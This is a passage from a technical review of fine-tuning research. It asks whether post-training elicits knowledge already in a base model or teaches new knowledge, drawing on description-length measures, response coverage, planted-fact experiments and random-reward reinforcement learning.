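Because the definition includes the target score, it can also account for Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that scores keep rising with more examples. The same model may need a few hundred bytes to reach 72% and far more to reach 90%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not get far beyond 78.4% even with much longer programs. They set no length below which an addition counts as superficial, because they see no principled way to choose one.

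Their results also count against Chen, Perin and colleagues' use of the last layer to measure superficial knowledge. For Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, training only that layer gave neither a short program nor a high score.

### Why post-trained models need shorter programs

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the GSM8K and IFEval measurements on randomly initialized, pretrained and post-trained checkpoints. With random weights, no program they tried got Olmo3-7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. With pretrained weights, the best program was about 625 kilobytes long and reached 67.6%. For pretrained SmolLM3, the best score was 58.4%, and scores kept rising until programs reached 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, SmolLM3 reached 82.8%, and making programs longer than 1.25 kilobytes barely improved scores for either model.

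Post-training shortens the program because it puts into the weights what the program would otherwise have to supply. Part of this is surely format, but part could be mathematics, since the post-training data of both models included material from GSM8K's training set. In most of the experiments, "pretrained" also means the end of the first stage of pretraining, and SmolLM3 then trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training began. If this comparison used the same checkpoint, it includes the effect of those tokens too. The shorter programs therefore don't prove that post-training only brought out existing skill.

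The 6.2-gigabyte figure is also a loose upper bound. Three billion weights at 16 bits each take about that much space, so the program was probably a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. The fine-tuning data took only 30 million bits, less than 4 megabytes. A program that stored the data and repeated the training should in principle reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length. The other figures could also fall if someone found shorter programs. The complexity of a task without a model is even harder to estimate, so nobody can yet directly measure how much information a model contains about a task.

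### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues measure what happens during supervised fine-tuning itself. They start from the loss on each answer, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gives it. An answer with probability 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/64 has a loss of 6 bits. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on training example i just before the model first trains on it, and L the average loss on new examples after all training. Excess description length, or EDL, is

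EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L).

To explain the formula, they imagine that Alice and Bob have identical copies of a base model. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob each answer, compressed using the model's current probabilities, and both then train their copies on it in the same way. In total she sends ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ bits. Encoding each new answer with the trained model would still take L bits, or n·L bits for n answers. The difference, ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ − n·L bits, is the information about the task that the model has gained from training.

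Two hypothetical training runs both end with a loss of 1 bit. In the first, the losses on successive examples are 6, 4, 1, 1 and so on. The EDL is (6 − 1) + (4 − 1) = 8 bits, however long the run continues. This looks like learning a format, because the loss stops falling after two examples. In the second, the loss falls steadily from 2 bits to 1 over 1,000 examples. It is half a bit above its final value on average, so the EDL is about 500 bits, which looks like teaching.

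The two runs also differ in how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. In the format run, it falls from 0.8 bits with 10 examples to 0.008 with 1,000. Stopping the steady run after 100 examples would leave a loss of 1.9 bits and give an EDL of 5 bits, or 0.05 per example, compared with 0.5 per example for the full 1,000. Donoway and colleagues treat a falling figure as a sign of elicitation and a rising one as a sign of teaching.

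A weak base model can also produce a small EDL. Suppose it learns to answer with one of four letters but knows none of the answers, so its loss settles at 2 bits, the same as guessing. Losses of 6, 4, 2, 2 and so on give an EDL of 6 bits, less than in the first run. A small EDL is therefore evidence of elicitation only if the final loss is much lower than the loss from guessing.

The EDL also depends on the training settings. If a lower learning rate made the model take ten times as many examples to learn the same format, the EDL would be about ten times as large, and elicitation could look like teaching. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise keeping the training procedure fixed when comparing models. Their analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

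### Format and skill in a toy model

Real tasks often require a model to learn a format and a skill at the same time. Donoway and colleagues represent this with a toy model in which the loss has two parts. The format part falls in a straight line to zero within a few examples, and the skill part falls the same way over many more. Suppose the format part starts at 4 bits and takes 10 examples, while the skill part starts at 2 bits and takes 1,000. If training stops after n examples, the EDL in bits is:

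| Examples | From format | From skill | Total per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

The EDL per example falls once the model has learned the format, rises again as it acquires the skill, and falls for good when nothing is left to learn. If the model had the skill from the start, the EDL per example would not rise again. A researcher who stopped at 100 examples would see only the first fall and could mistake teaching for elicitation.

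Donoway and colleagues suggest computing the loss only on the answer, without words such as "The answer is", or teaching the format beforehand. The first method doesn't help with lettered questions, because to produce the single letter the model needs both the knowledge and symbol binding, the ability to link each letter to its option. Teaching the binding first, for example with colour-copying questions, would work better.

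Another of their toy models resembles teaching separate facts. Each training example shows one of K facts at random, and the model can use a fact once it has seen it. The EDL per example rises until about 1.8·K examples and then falls. If there are 1,000 facts and knowing each one saves 2 bits, the total EDL approaches 2,000 bits, a hundred times the 20 bits for the format in the table. When the answers are random, the expected EDL is zero even if the model memorizes them, because memorizing does not help with new examples. Researchers can therefore shuffle the answers to check that a measured EDL comes from something the model could learn.

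### Experiments with excess description length

*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) applies EDL to real models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large part of a model's best performance.

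Donoway and colleagues preview experiments with the same measure on models from several families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. In the most convincing experiment, they first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator, and then fine-tuned it on a task that required the skill. This preparation changed the task's EDL pattern from teaching to elicitation and reduced the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers changed the model's prior knowledge themselves, this is much better evidence than a comparison of unrelated strong and weak models.

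They also found that an adapter can absorb only about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation, and more than 1 bit per parameter for teaching, before it does worse than full fine-tuning. For an adapter with a million parameters, the limit is 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation and over a million for teaching. They have no theoretical explanation for these values.

An adapter can store far more than elicitation requires. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters to memorize random token sequences, which contain no pattern to learn. The LoRA adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter on a very small model and 2 to 2.5 on two Qwen2.5 models. At 2 bits per parameter, an ordinary adapter for a model with 7 billion weights could hold about 10 megabytes, enough for the answers to 40 million four-option questions. Using LoRA therefore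 does not rule out teaching.

### Response coverage

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model the right answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model has to find the right answer itself before training can reward it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, describe how likely it is to do so with a quantity called the coverage profile:

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = the probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N.

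Here x is a random prompt, π̂ is the model, π is a reference source of good answers, and y is an answer drawn from π. The profile is the share of good answers to which the model assigns at most 1/N of the probability that the reference does. Despite the name, a low value is good.

Suppose that each of ten prompts has one right answer, which the reference always gives. The model gives it a probability of 0.1 for seven prompts and 0.00001 for the other three. At N = 64, the cutoff is 1/64, or about 0.016, so three of the ten right answers fall below it and the coverage profile is 0.3. In Best-of-N, the model writes N answers to each prompt, and an automatic check picks out a right one if there is one. With 64 answers, this will almost always succeed on the seven prompts and almost never on the three. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that, in general, the shortfall of Best-of-N with about N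 samples is proportional to the coverage profile, up to constant factors. They add that reinforcement learning is less well understood, though it probably needs some form of coverage too.

If a right answer has probability p, the chance that N samples contain at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With 64 samples, the chance of finding at least one right answer to a prompt is 47% for a model with p = 0.01 and 0.06% for a model with p = 0.00001. Common methods of reinforcement learning compare the rewards of different answers to the same prompt, so if all 64 answers are wrong and get zero reward, training doesn't favor any of them over the others. The second model's score might still change for other reasons, since even random rewards can raise some models' scores, but it could hardly learn the right answers this way. It would need about 69,000 samples per prompt for a 50% chance of finding a right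 answer.

Format training can raise coverage a great deal without adding knowledge. Suppose a model solves a problem half of the time but puts the result in the required box only once in fifty attempts. Its probability of earning a reward is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. A weaker model that uses the box equally rarely solves the problem once in 2,000 attempts, so its probability is 0.00001. If format training makes both models always use the box, their probabilities rise fiftyfold, to 0.5 and 0.0005. The stronger model then often earns a reward, but 64 samples from the weaker one contain a right answer only 3% of the time.

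### Secrets that a model never guesses

Tan and colleagues demonstrated the problem using facts that a model could not have known. They trained adapters on a small Qwen2.5 model to read identification numbers from invented personnel records, using supervised fine-tuning for some and GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, for others. They also planted questions such as "What is the code of user80400?" among the training examples. The answers were two-digit codes that appeared nowhere in the prompts. Both methods reached 100% on the reading task, but supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the codes, and GRPO stored none.

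Before training, the model gave a two-digit code an average probability of about 1 in 550. When a code appeared 64 times in the training set, GRPO sampled 1,536 answers to its question, and between 0 and 10 were right. Training raised the average probability only to about 1 in 480. Even the code that the model guessed ten times became only about 40% more probable, so a few rewarded answers were not enough to teach it. In another version of the experiment, the researchers planted eight-digit numbers. The model never guessed one, while supervised fine-tuning stored 60% of the information in them.

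A gain from reinforcement learning is therefore better evidence of elicitation than a gain from supervised fine-tuning, at least when right answers are hard to guess. With four lettered options, a model that knows nothing still gets about 16 of 64 answers right by guessing, and training could gradually teach it the right answers. So good coverage on a multiple-choice test can come from guessing among a few options.

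### Where coverage comes from

Chen, Huang and colleagues assume that the pretraining text contains good answers to the task with reasonable probability. Under this assumption, they prove that coverage can improve faster with more training data than the average loss on whole answers does, and for some kinds of model almost regardless of answer length. If good answers are too rare in that text, learning to predict it well gives no reason to expect good coverage.

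The loss can mislead. Suppose an answer occurs once in 1,000 examples and a model learns from 500. There is a 61% chance that the answer never appears in those 500, and a model that exactly matched them would then give the answer zero probability. Its expected loss on new data would be infinite, because the answer will eventually turn up, even though the model would have missed only 0.1% of good answers.

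In experiments on finding paths in graphs, the model's fit to the data kept improving during training while its coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted Best-of-N success better than fit did. Pretraining loss, which Snell and colleagues used to measure strength, may therefore be a poor guide to how much a base model will gain from reinforcement learning.

### What can be computed before training

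The three measures respond differently to the same base model:

| Base model | Shortest program for a high score | EDL of format training | Probability of a rewarded answer before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the knowledge, lacks the format | Short | Small, with a low final loss | Low |
| Lacks both | Long | Small, with a high final loss | Very low |
| Has both | Very short | Near zero | High |

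Researchers can compute EDL only after training, because it depends on the losses during training and the final test loss. They can bound task complexity before training by trying prompts, since a prompt that reaches the target score is a short program. But a failed prompt proves little, and the other two kinds of program require training.

Coverage is the most practical of the three to estimate for a real model before training it. The exact profile usually can't be computed, because it depends on the unknown probabilities of the reference source. But if a program can check the answers, researchers can sample from the base model and count how many are right. A few hundred samples are usually enough to tell a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.00001. Telling 0.00001 from zero takes far more, about 300,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing even one right answer. For a short answer with fixed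 wording, researchers can compute the probability directly from the model's token probabilities, as in sequence scoring.

Low coverage can come from an unfamiliar answer format as well as from missing knowledge. Sampling again with a few solved examples in the prompt can help distinguish the two. If right answers become common, the model already had the ability. If they stay rare, the cause remains uncertain. For example, OLMo-1B stayed close to chance on lettered questions when given three solved examples, even where sequence scoring showed that it had some of the knowledge needed.

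## Experiments on facts whose presence in the model is known

Sampling a base model's answers or tracking its loss during training gives only indirect evidence of what it knew. Researchers can establish this more directly, one fact at a time, by planting invented facts in a model or by asking it about each real fact many times before fine-tuning. They then fine-tune the model on questions about some of the facts and test it on the others. The fine-tuning examples don't contain the answers to the test questions, so if the model starts answering them correctly, it must have learned the answers earlier or guessed them. In the score formula, the researchers know k beforehand and Δk is close to zero, so a higher score has to come from e.

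*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) points out that researchers can also make sure no invented fact follows from the others, so that a right answer shows recall rather than reasoning.

### Synthetic biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave the first clear demonstration that a model can store facts which later question-and-answer training fails to bring out. The experiment went as follows:

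1. Invent 100,000 people, each with a unique name and a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. A sixth attribute, the city where the person works, follows from the employer.
2. Write a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates.
3. Pretrain a small model from scratch on these biographies and nothing else.
4. Fine-tune it on six questions about each person in one half of the population, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"
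5. Ask the same six questions about the other half and count only exact answers.

After 540 passes through the biographies, a model with 124 million weights could continue them almost perfectly, getting the first token of each attribute right more than 99% of the time. Full fine-tuning then taught it to answer nearly every question about the first half of the people, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half correctly. More than half of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the biographies. The model got 33% of the birth dates right. A model more than five times as large, pretrained for 1,350 passes, did no better, and neither did fine-tuning with LoRA adapters of many sizes.

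The result changed completely when the pretraining text described each person in several ways. With the same architecture and training settings, the scores on the second half were:

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five with different wording, in a fixed order | 41% |
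| Five with the same sentences, in different orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording, in different orders | 96.6% |

If we count a fact as known when the model can complete it in a biography, k is close to 1 in both the first row and the last. Guesses almost never succeed, so the score is roughly k·e, and e is about 0.1 in one row and 0.97 in the other. The two models got the same format training, but pretraining had stored the facts differently in each.

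### Why the restatements matter

To find out where the model stored a fact, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes on its final layer at different points in a biography. When each person had only one biography, a probe predicted the employer almost every time at the token just before the employer's name, but only about 2% of the time, close to chance, at earlier tokens. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton who studied communications at MIT works at Meta" rather than "Anya works at Meta". A question that gives only the name lacks the details the model needs to retrieve the answer.

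When a model had trained on five reworded and reshuffled biographies of each person, the probes predicted all six attributes almost perfectly before the first one had appeared. The sentence before the employer varies across these biographies but the name doesn't, so the name is the only reliable clue. The accuracy of a second set of probes, applied to the model's state after the name alone, closely predicted how well each model would do after fine-tuning.

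The single-biography model has latent knowledge of Anya's employer in the sense that some prompt makes the right answer the most probable, but training on thousands of examples of the test format did not help it answer a plain question. The gain from format training can therefore be small even when the facts are in the weights and the format is new to the model, because the facts may be tied to cues that the question doesn't contain.

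Real models are probably less affected, because a model can learn a good way of storing facts from other people's biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 people with five varied biographies each and fine-tuned only on questions about these new people. The score for the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Replacing the added biographies with ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the facts that are covered well have to resemble the others.

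Mixing the questions into pretraining also worked. A model pretrained on all the biographies and on questions about half the people answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly, even though it saw only one biography per person. Developers who put instruction data into pretraining may therefore be making knowledge easier to retrieve as well as teaching a format. But older base models caught up with newer ones on MMLU after equal fine-tuning, so this benefit can't have been large on that benchmark.

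### Facts learned by rote

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They made the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B memorize strings such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". The token [X] had no meaning, but in this set of strings it always stood between a person and that person's mother. The model memorized 100 invented facts this way for each of five relations. Fine-tuning on 50 facts per relation, with one ordinary wording such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", then raised its accuracy on new wordings from 36% to 76%. Scores also improved substantially in seven other models with up to 14 billion parameters.

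In one test, a model fine-tuned on a single fact about a book's author reached 76% accuracy on new wordings of all 100 author facts. One example cannot have supplied the other 99 answers, so this is strong evidence that fine-tuning elicited knowledge the model already had.

The amount elicited depended on how thoroughly the model had memorized the facts beforehand. For the author relation, the same fine-tuning on 50 facts gave these results:

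| Passes through the facts | Recall when prompted with [X] | Accuracy on new wordings after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 98% |

The last column includes the 50 facts used in fine-tuning, so it overstates accuracy on the others. The same pattern still appears on a larger scale with weak and strong base models, where identical training brings out more knowledge from a model that has more of it. Accuracy also rose between 6 and 10 passes, although recall was already perfect, so the recall test missed some of the difference between these models.

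The two experiments can be reconciled by what comes before the answer in the training text. In the memorized strings, only the name and [X] come before it, so the model has to associate the answer with the name. In a fixed biography, the model can associate the employer with all the details that come between it and the name. Wu and colleagues also found that the method failed when they left out [X] and had the model memorize bare pairs of names. Repetition therefore does no harm as long as the model stores the facts under cues that the later question will contain.

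### Stating a fact and building on it

Invented biographies and memorized strings are unlike the text that real models learn from. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (October 2026), Mehri and Schütze tested whether the way a fact is stored also matters for knowledge from ordinary pretraining. For a given task, they call a fact *active* if the model can generalize from it, and *inert* if the model can recall it but cannot generalize from it.

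Their method takes a relation the model already knows, such as which continent a place is in, and relabels the answers. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". The researchers then fine-tune all the model's weights on some of the places, using sentences about an imaginary novel in which every place has an animal emblem. The model learns that the emblem of Paris is the crab, but the sentences don't mention that the emblems are related to continents. The researchers then test whether the model gives "crab" for Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning data. It can work this out only by using what it already knows about Munich.

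Mehri and Schütze took three measurements for each relation:

- *Recall* is how often the model, before fine-tuning, picks the right answer from all the answers in the original relation, such as "Europe" after "Paris is located in".
- *Linear readability* is how well a linear probe can predict the original answer from the model's internal state at the end of the subject's name, again before fine-tuning. Each prediction comes from a probe that has not seen that subject.
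- *Generalization* is how often the fine-tuned model picks the right new label for subjects left out of the fine-tuning, in a sentence with new wording.

They did this for 70 relations in eleven models with between 2 and 27 billion weights. Every model learned all its training labels perfectly, so differences in generalization did not come from incomplete training. The correlations with generalization, calculated separately for each model, were:

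| Predictor | Correlation, lowest to highest of the eleven models |
|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability, with recall held constant | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear readability, with all four controls held constant | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, with linear readability held constant | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The four controls are recall, the number of possible answers, the number of subjects in the fine-tuning data, and how often the subjects appear in a large pretraining corpus. On its own, linear readability accounts for 76% to 85% of the variation, and recall accounts for 40% to 55% (the squared correlations). The choice of labels made little difference. In one model, the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 when 13 other categories of words replaced animals.

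The fine-tuned model's errors support the same conclusion. The researchers translated each wrong label back into the answer it stood for, so that "zebra" for Munich became "Asia", and checked whether the probe or the original model had ranked that answer among its top three. The wrong answer was in the probe's top three for 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among subjects. It was in the original model's top three for 11.5% of errors, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. Most of the wrong answers were in neither top three.

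A model can thus state a fact without being able to build on it. This matters for format training when the required answer is an arbitrary label that the model has to learn from examples, as in MNLI, which uses label words for relations between sentences. If a model's judgments about those relations are hard to read off its internal state, brief training may not connect those judgments to the labels. In lettered questions, by contrast, the prompt lists which letter goes with which answer.

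Some of this correlation is to be expected, however, because fitting a linear probe is similar to fine-tuning on the new labels. Both methods learn to sort the same subjects into the same groups from the same number of examples, and both are then tested on subjects not seen in training, so relations that suit one would tend to suit the other. The experiment also only measured linear readability, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li changed it by varying the biographies. Together, the two studies make a causal role for linear readability much more likely than either does alone.

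### Sorting real facts before fine-tuning

The other way to establish what a model knows is to test it before fine-tuning. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They gave the model each question with ten different sets of four solved examples. For each set they collected one greedy answer, produced by choosing the most probable token at every step, and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four groups: those for which the greedy answer was always right, those for which it was sometimes right, those for which only random samples were ever right, and those for which no answer was right.

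Fine-tuning on facts from only one group at a time, with training stopped when scores on separate questions peaked, gave these percentages of right answers to test questions:

| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test facts | Always right before | Sometimes right before | Right only in random samples | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right before | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
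| Sometimes right before | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2 | 95.0 | 59.2 | 8.6 | 0.4 |
| Never right before | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 |

In the last row, a model fine-tuned only on facts it did not know still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had known best. The examples had taught it how to answer, and it made little difference whether it knew the answers in them. No model in the table scored above 1% on the facts in the last column. The elicitation reading predicts this pattern, and Ye, Yang and colleagues later found much the same with Llama models.

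But the model could already produce most of this knowledge before fine-tuning. By definition, it could give the "always right" answers when the prompt included four solved examples, so fine-tuning mainly made those examples unnecessary. The gain is clearer in the column for facts that the model had got right only in random samples. Its most probable answer was never right for these facts before fine-tuning, and was right for up to 12.1% of them afterwards. Training on facts that the model sometimes got right helped most, probably because it trained the model to choose an answer when it was uncertain.

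### False answers after training on unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues had a different main question, which was whether teaching a model new facts makes it more likely to state false ones. They mixed known and unknown facts in various proportions and kept training until the model had memorized everything. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Test scores peaked when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones, and then fell as it learned the rest. A straight-line formula described the scores well:

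accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3·K − 8.3·U,

where K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned, and U the same for unknown facts. With half the set known and half unknown, learning only the known half gives about 40.6%, and learning everything gives 36.4%. In the extreme case of a set with no known facts, memorizing it all reduced the score on the best-known test facts from 95.6% to 55.8%. The harm also spread to kinds of question that were not in the training data.

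Replacing the unknown answers in the training set with "I don't know" prevented most of this. After full training, the model answered 55.6% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, the same accuracy as when training stopped early.

These results come from one model, now several generations old, but the later experiments on Llama models support the main finding. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two explanations other researchers have offered for the false answers. A model may answer unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers it was given for unfamiliar training examples, or it may overgeneralize, so that the newly learned names become more probable even where they are irrelevant.

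After format training, a model's score can understate what it knows if the training lasted too long or used many facts that were new to the model. The same question set will contain more such facts for a weak base model than for a strong one. The weak model may then lose some of the little it knew, which would make its gain look even smaller.

### How fast a model learns a fact

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, measured how quickly a model learns facts, instead of its final score. The facts were codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard list of signs of disease in which "ataxia", for example, has the code HP:0001251. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 800 of these codes 50 times each, and counted it as having latent knowledge of a code if at least one answer was right. Then they fine-tuned it on all 800 and tested it after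 each of 20 passes through them.

The share of codes the model could give rose from 2.8% to 71.9%. It took an average of 2.9 passes to learn the codes it had latent knowledge of and 11.4 to learn the others. By the end it had learned 98.4% of the first group and 69.7% of the second. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi compared several predictors using hazard ratios, which measure how much the chance of learning a fact in the next pass, if the model has not yet learned it, differs with each predictor. Latent knowledge had the highest ratio, at 2.72, followed by the number of diseases linked to a term in a curated database, at 2.42. Their ranking is uncertain because their margins of error overlap and the ratios are on different scales. The first compares having latent knowledge with not having it, and the second is for a difference of one standard deviation in the number of linked diseases.

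In contrast to the previous experiments, the large overall gain came mainly from teaching the model new knowledge, since most of the codes it learned had shown no sign of latent knowledge. Twenty passes of LoRA fine-tuning with five wordings of each fact were enough to teach it hundreds of new facts, and the speed of learning distinguished these from the facts it already partly knew.

A second experiment tested elicitation on facts left out of training. The researchers trained the model on 400 codes from the Gene Ontology, a similar list for the functions of genes, and tested it on others. Of 379 codes that the model had got wrong at the start, it got only 22 (5.8%) right after at least one of the 20 training passes. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, since a single correct answer was enough to count. Nearly all of the 22 were among the roughly 40 codes for which the model had shown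 latent knowledge. Practice with the format therefore brought out almost nothing in a set of codes about which the model had little latent knowledge. Training also made some answers worse. Of 43 codes that the model knew at the start, it got 24 wrong at some point, and the losses were greatest among codes outside the training set.

### Knowledge that a model never states

All the methods so far that test a model in advance count a fact as unknown if the right answer never appears. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, showed that this can be a mistake. They define knowledge of a fact by comparing every right answer with every plausible wrong one:

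K = the share of these pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score.

The score can be external, using only the model's token probabilities, or internal, using its hidden states. A model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal score gives a higher K than any external one.

The study tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it had not come up. The external scores were the probability of the answer, that probability corrected for length, and the probability that the model would say "True" when asked whether the answer was right. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions.

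One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The full correct answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Ranking by probability ordered three of them correctly, for a K of 0.375. The probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones, for a K of 1.

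On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. On 7.2% of the questions, the model gave no right answer in 1,000 attempts, even though the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers ensured that the right answer was among the candidates.

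This finding casts doubt on the other ways of deciding what a model knows. Some of the facts in the "never right" group of the 2024 study, or some of the codes that failed to appear in 50 samples, may have been in the model. Response coverage can also miss such knowledge, since it counts only answers that the model is reasonably likely to give. Planted facts are more reliable because the researchers know what the model read.

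It is less clear that fine-tuning could bring such knowledge out. Gekhman and colleagues did not try, and their models already knew how to give a short answer, so an unfamiliar format was not the obstacle. After fine-tuning, PaLM 2-S still scored close to zero on facts it had never given before, which is discouraging. Multiple-choice questions may reach this knowledge better, since the model only has to recognize the right answer, and asking the model whether an answer was true did give the best external score in every setting. A multiple-choice test can therefore reveal knowledge that an open question misses, and the gain from format training will depend on which kind of question the test uses.

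### From single facts to real tasks

Nearly all these experiments use facts that link one name to one answer. Most questions in a test such as MMLU require more than that. Questions on law or medicine, for example, can require combining several facts and applying them to a case. Invented facts also lack the connections that real ones have. A model that cannot recall where a real politician was born can often infer it from the politician's name, career and language, but it cannot do this when birth cities are assigned at random. The lack of such clues makes the measurements cleaner, but it also makes the invented facts less like real knowledge.

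Two studies of newly taught facts suggest that the difference matters. *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) uses 75 invented news items and 375 questions about their consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y)·y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4 (28). Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion weights or more did well when the item was in the prompt, but much worse when they had only been fine-tuned on it. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that the model itself had written about the news closed most of this gap in mathematics and coding, at least for the larger models. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights struggled even with the item in the prompt, so their difficulty was in using the fact rather than storing or retrieving it, and a change of format would not solve it.

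Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, ran about 4,000 fine-tuning experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 models. The models were generally poor at using facts taught by fine-tuning as a step in a longer chain of reasoning, even when they could state those facts when asked directly and had trained on similar reasoning examples. This resembles the gap between recalling a fact and reasoning from it, although these facts did not come from pretraining.

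They also found that question-and-answer pairs were among the most effective ways of teaching a model facts, and encyclopedia-style articles among the least effective. After training on 259 Wikipedia articles about events in 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered only 11% of questions about them. Format-specific fine-tuning is therefore well suited to teaching any facts that its examples share with the test, so a researcher who wants to measure elicitation has to keep the two sets of facts separate, as the experiments on planted and pre-sorted facts did.

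## Reinforcement learning that rewards only format, or nothing

Keeping the training facts separate from the test facts works as a control for recall, but practice on one mathematics problem can improve a model's performance on others. With reinforcement learning, researchers can instead keep the practice problems, remove the information about which answers are right, and measure how much of the gain remains.

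### Rewards without information about right answers

In its common form, GRPO, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to a question, for example eight.
2. A program extracts the final result from each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it does not.
3. Each answer gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
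4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

A format-only reward gives 1 to any answer with a result in a box, whether or not the result is right. A random reward doesn't depend on the answer but on something like a coin toss, so right and wrong answers have the same expected advantage, zero. If the score still rises, the rewards cannot have taught the model which answers are right, so whatever produces the right answers must already be in the base model. This could be mathematical skill or memory of the test.

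### Large gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mathematics-focused base model that also gained so much from Wang and Heckel's test-time alignment. They trained it on the same collection of problems each time and changed only the reward. It scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training and as follows afterwards:

| Reward | What earns a reward of 1 | After 150 steps | After 300 steps | Gain after 300 steps |
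|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | The right answer | 78.2% | 78.5% | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer | 76.4% | 76.5% | 27.1 |
| Wrong | The most common answer, using only questions where it is wrong | 73.6% | 73.5% | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, chosen by chance | 65.0% | 70.8% | 21.4 |
| Format only | Any result in a box | 71.4% | 63.2% | 13.8 |

Random rewards brought almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Their apparent advantage over format-only rewards depends on when training stops. The format-only model was 6 points ahead after 150 steps, but then lost ground. Rewarding wrong answers is more reasonable than it seems, because many of them are close to the right ones and the model still has to produce a result that the program can extract.

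Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse, and the OLMo models improved substantially only with true rewards. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Explaining the Qwen2.5-Math result therefore requires showing both how random rewards can change a model at all and how this model differs from the others.

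### How much of the gain is format

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, made the most careful attempt to separate format from other gains. They trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem about the wind pressure on a sail, and compared true and format-only rewards. They also tried training with no reward, using only an *entropy term*, a part of the training objective that favours more varied text. The scores, in per cent, were:

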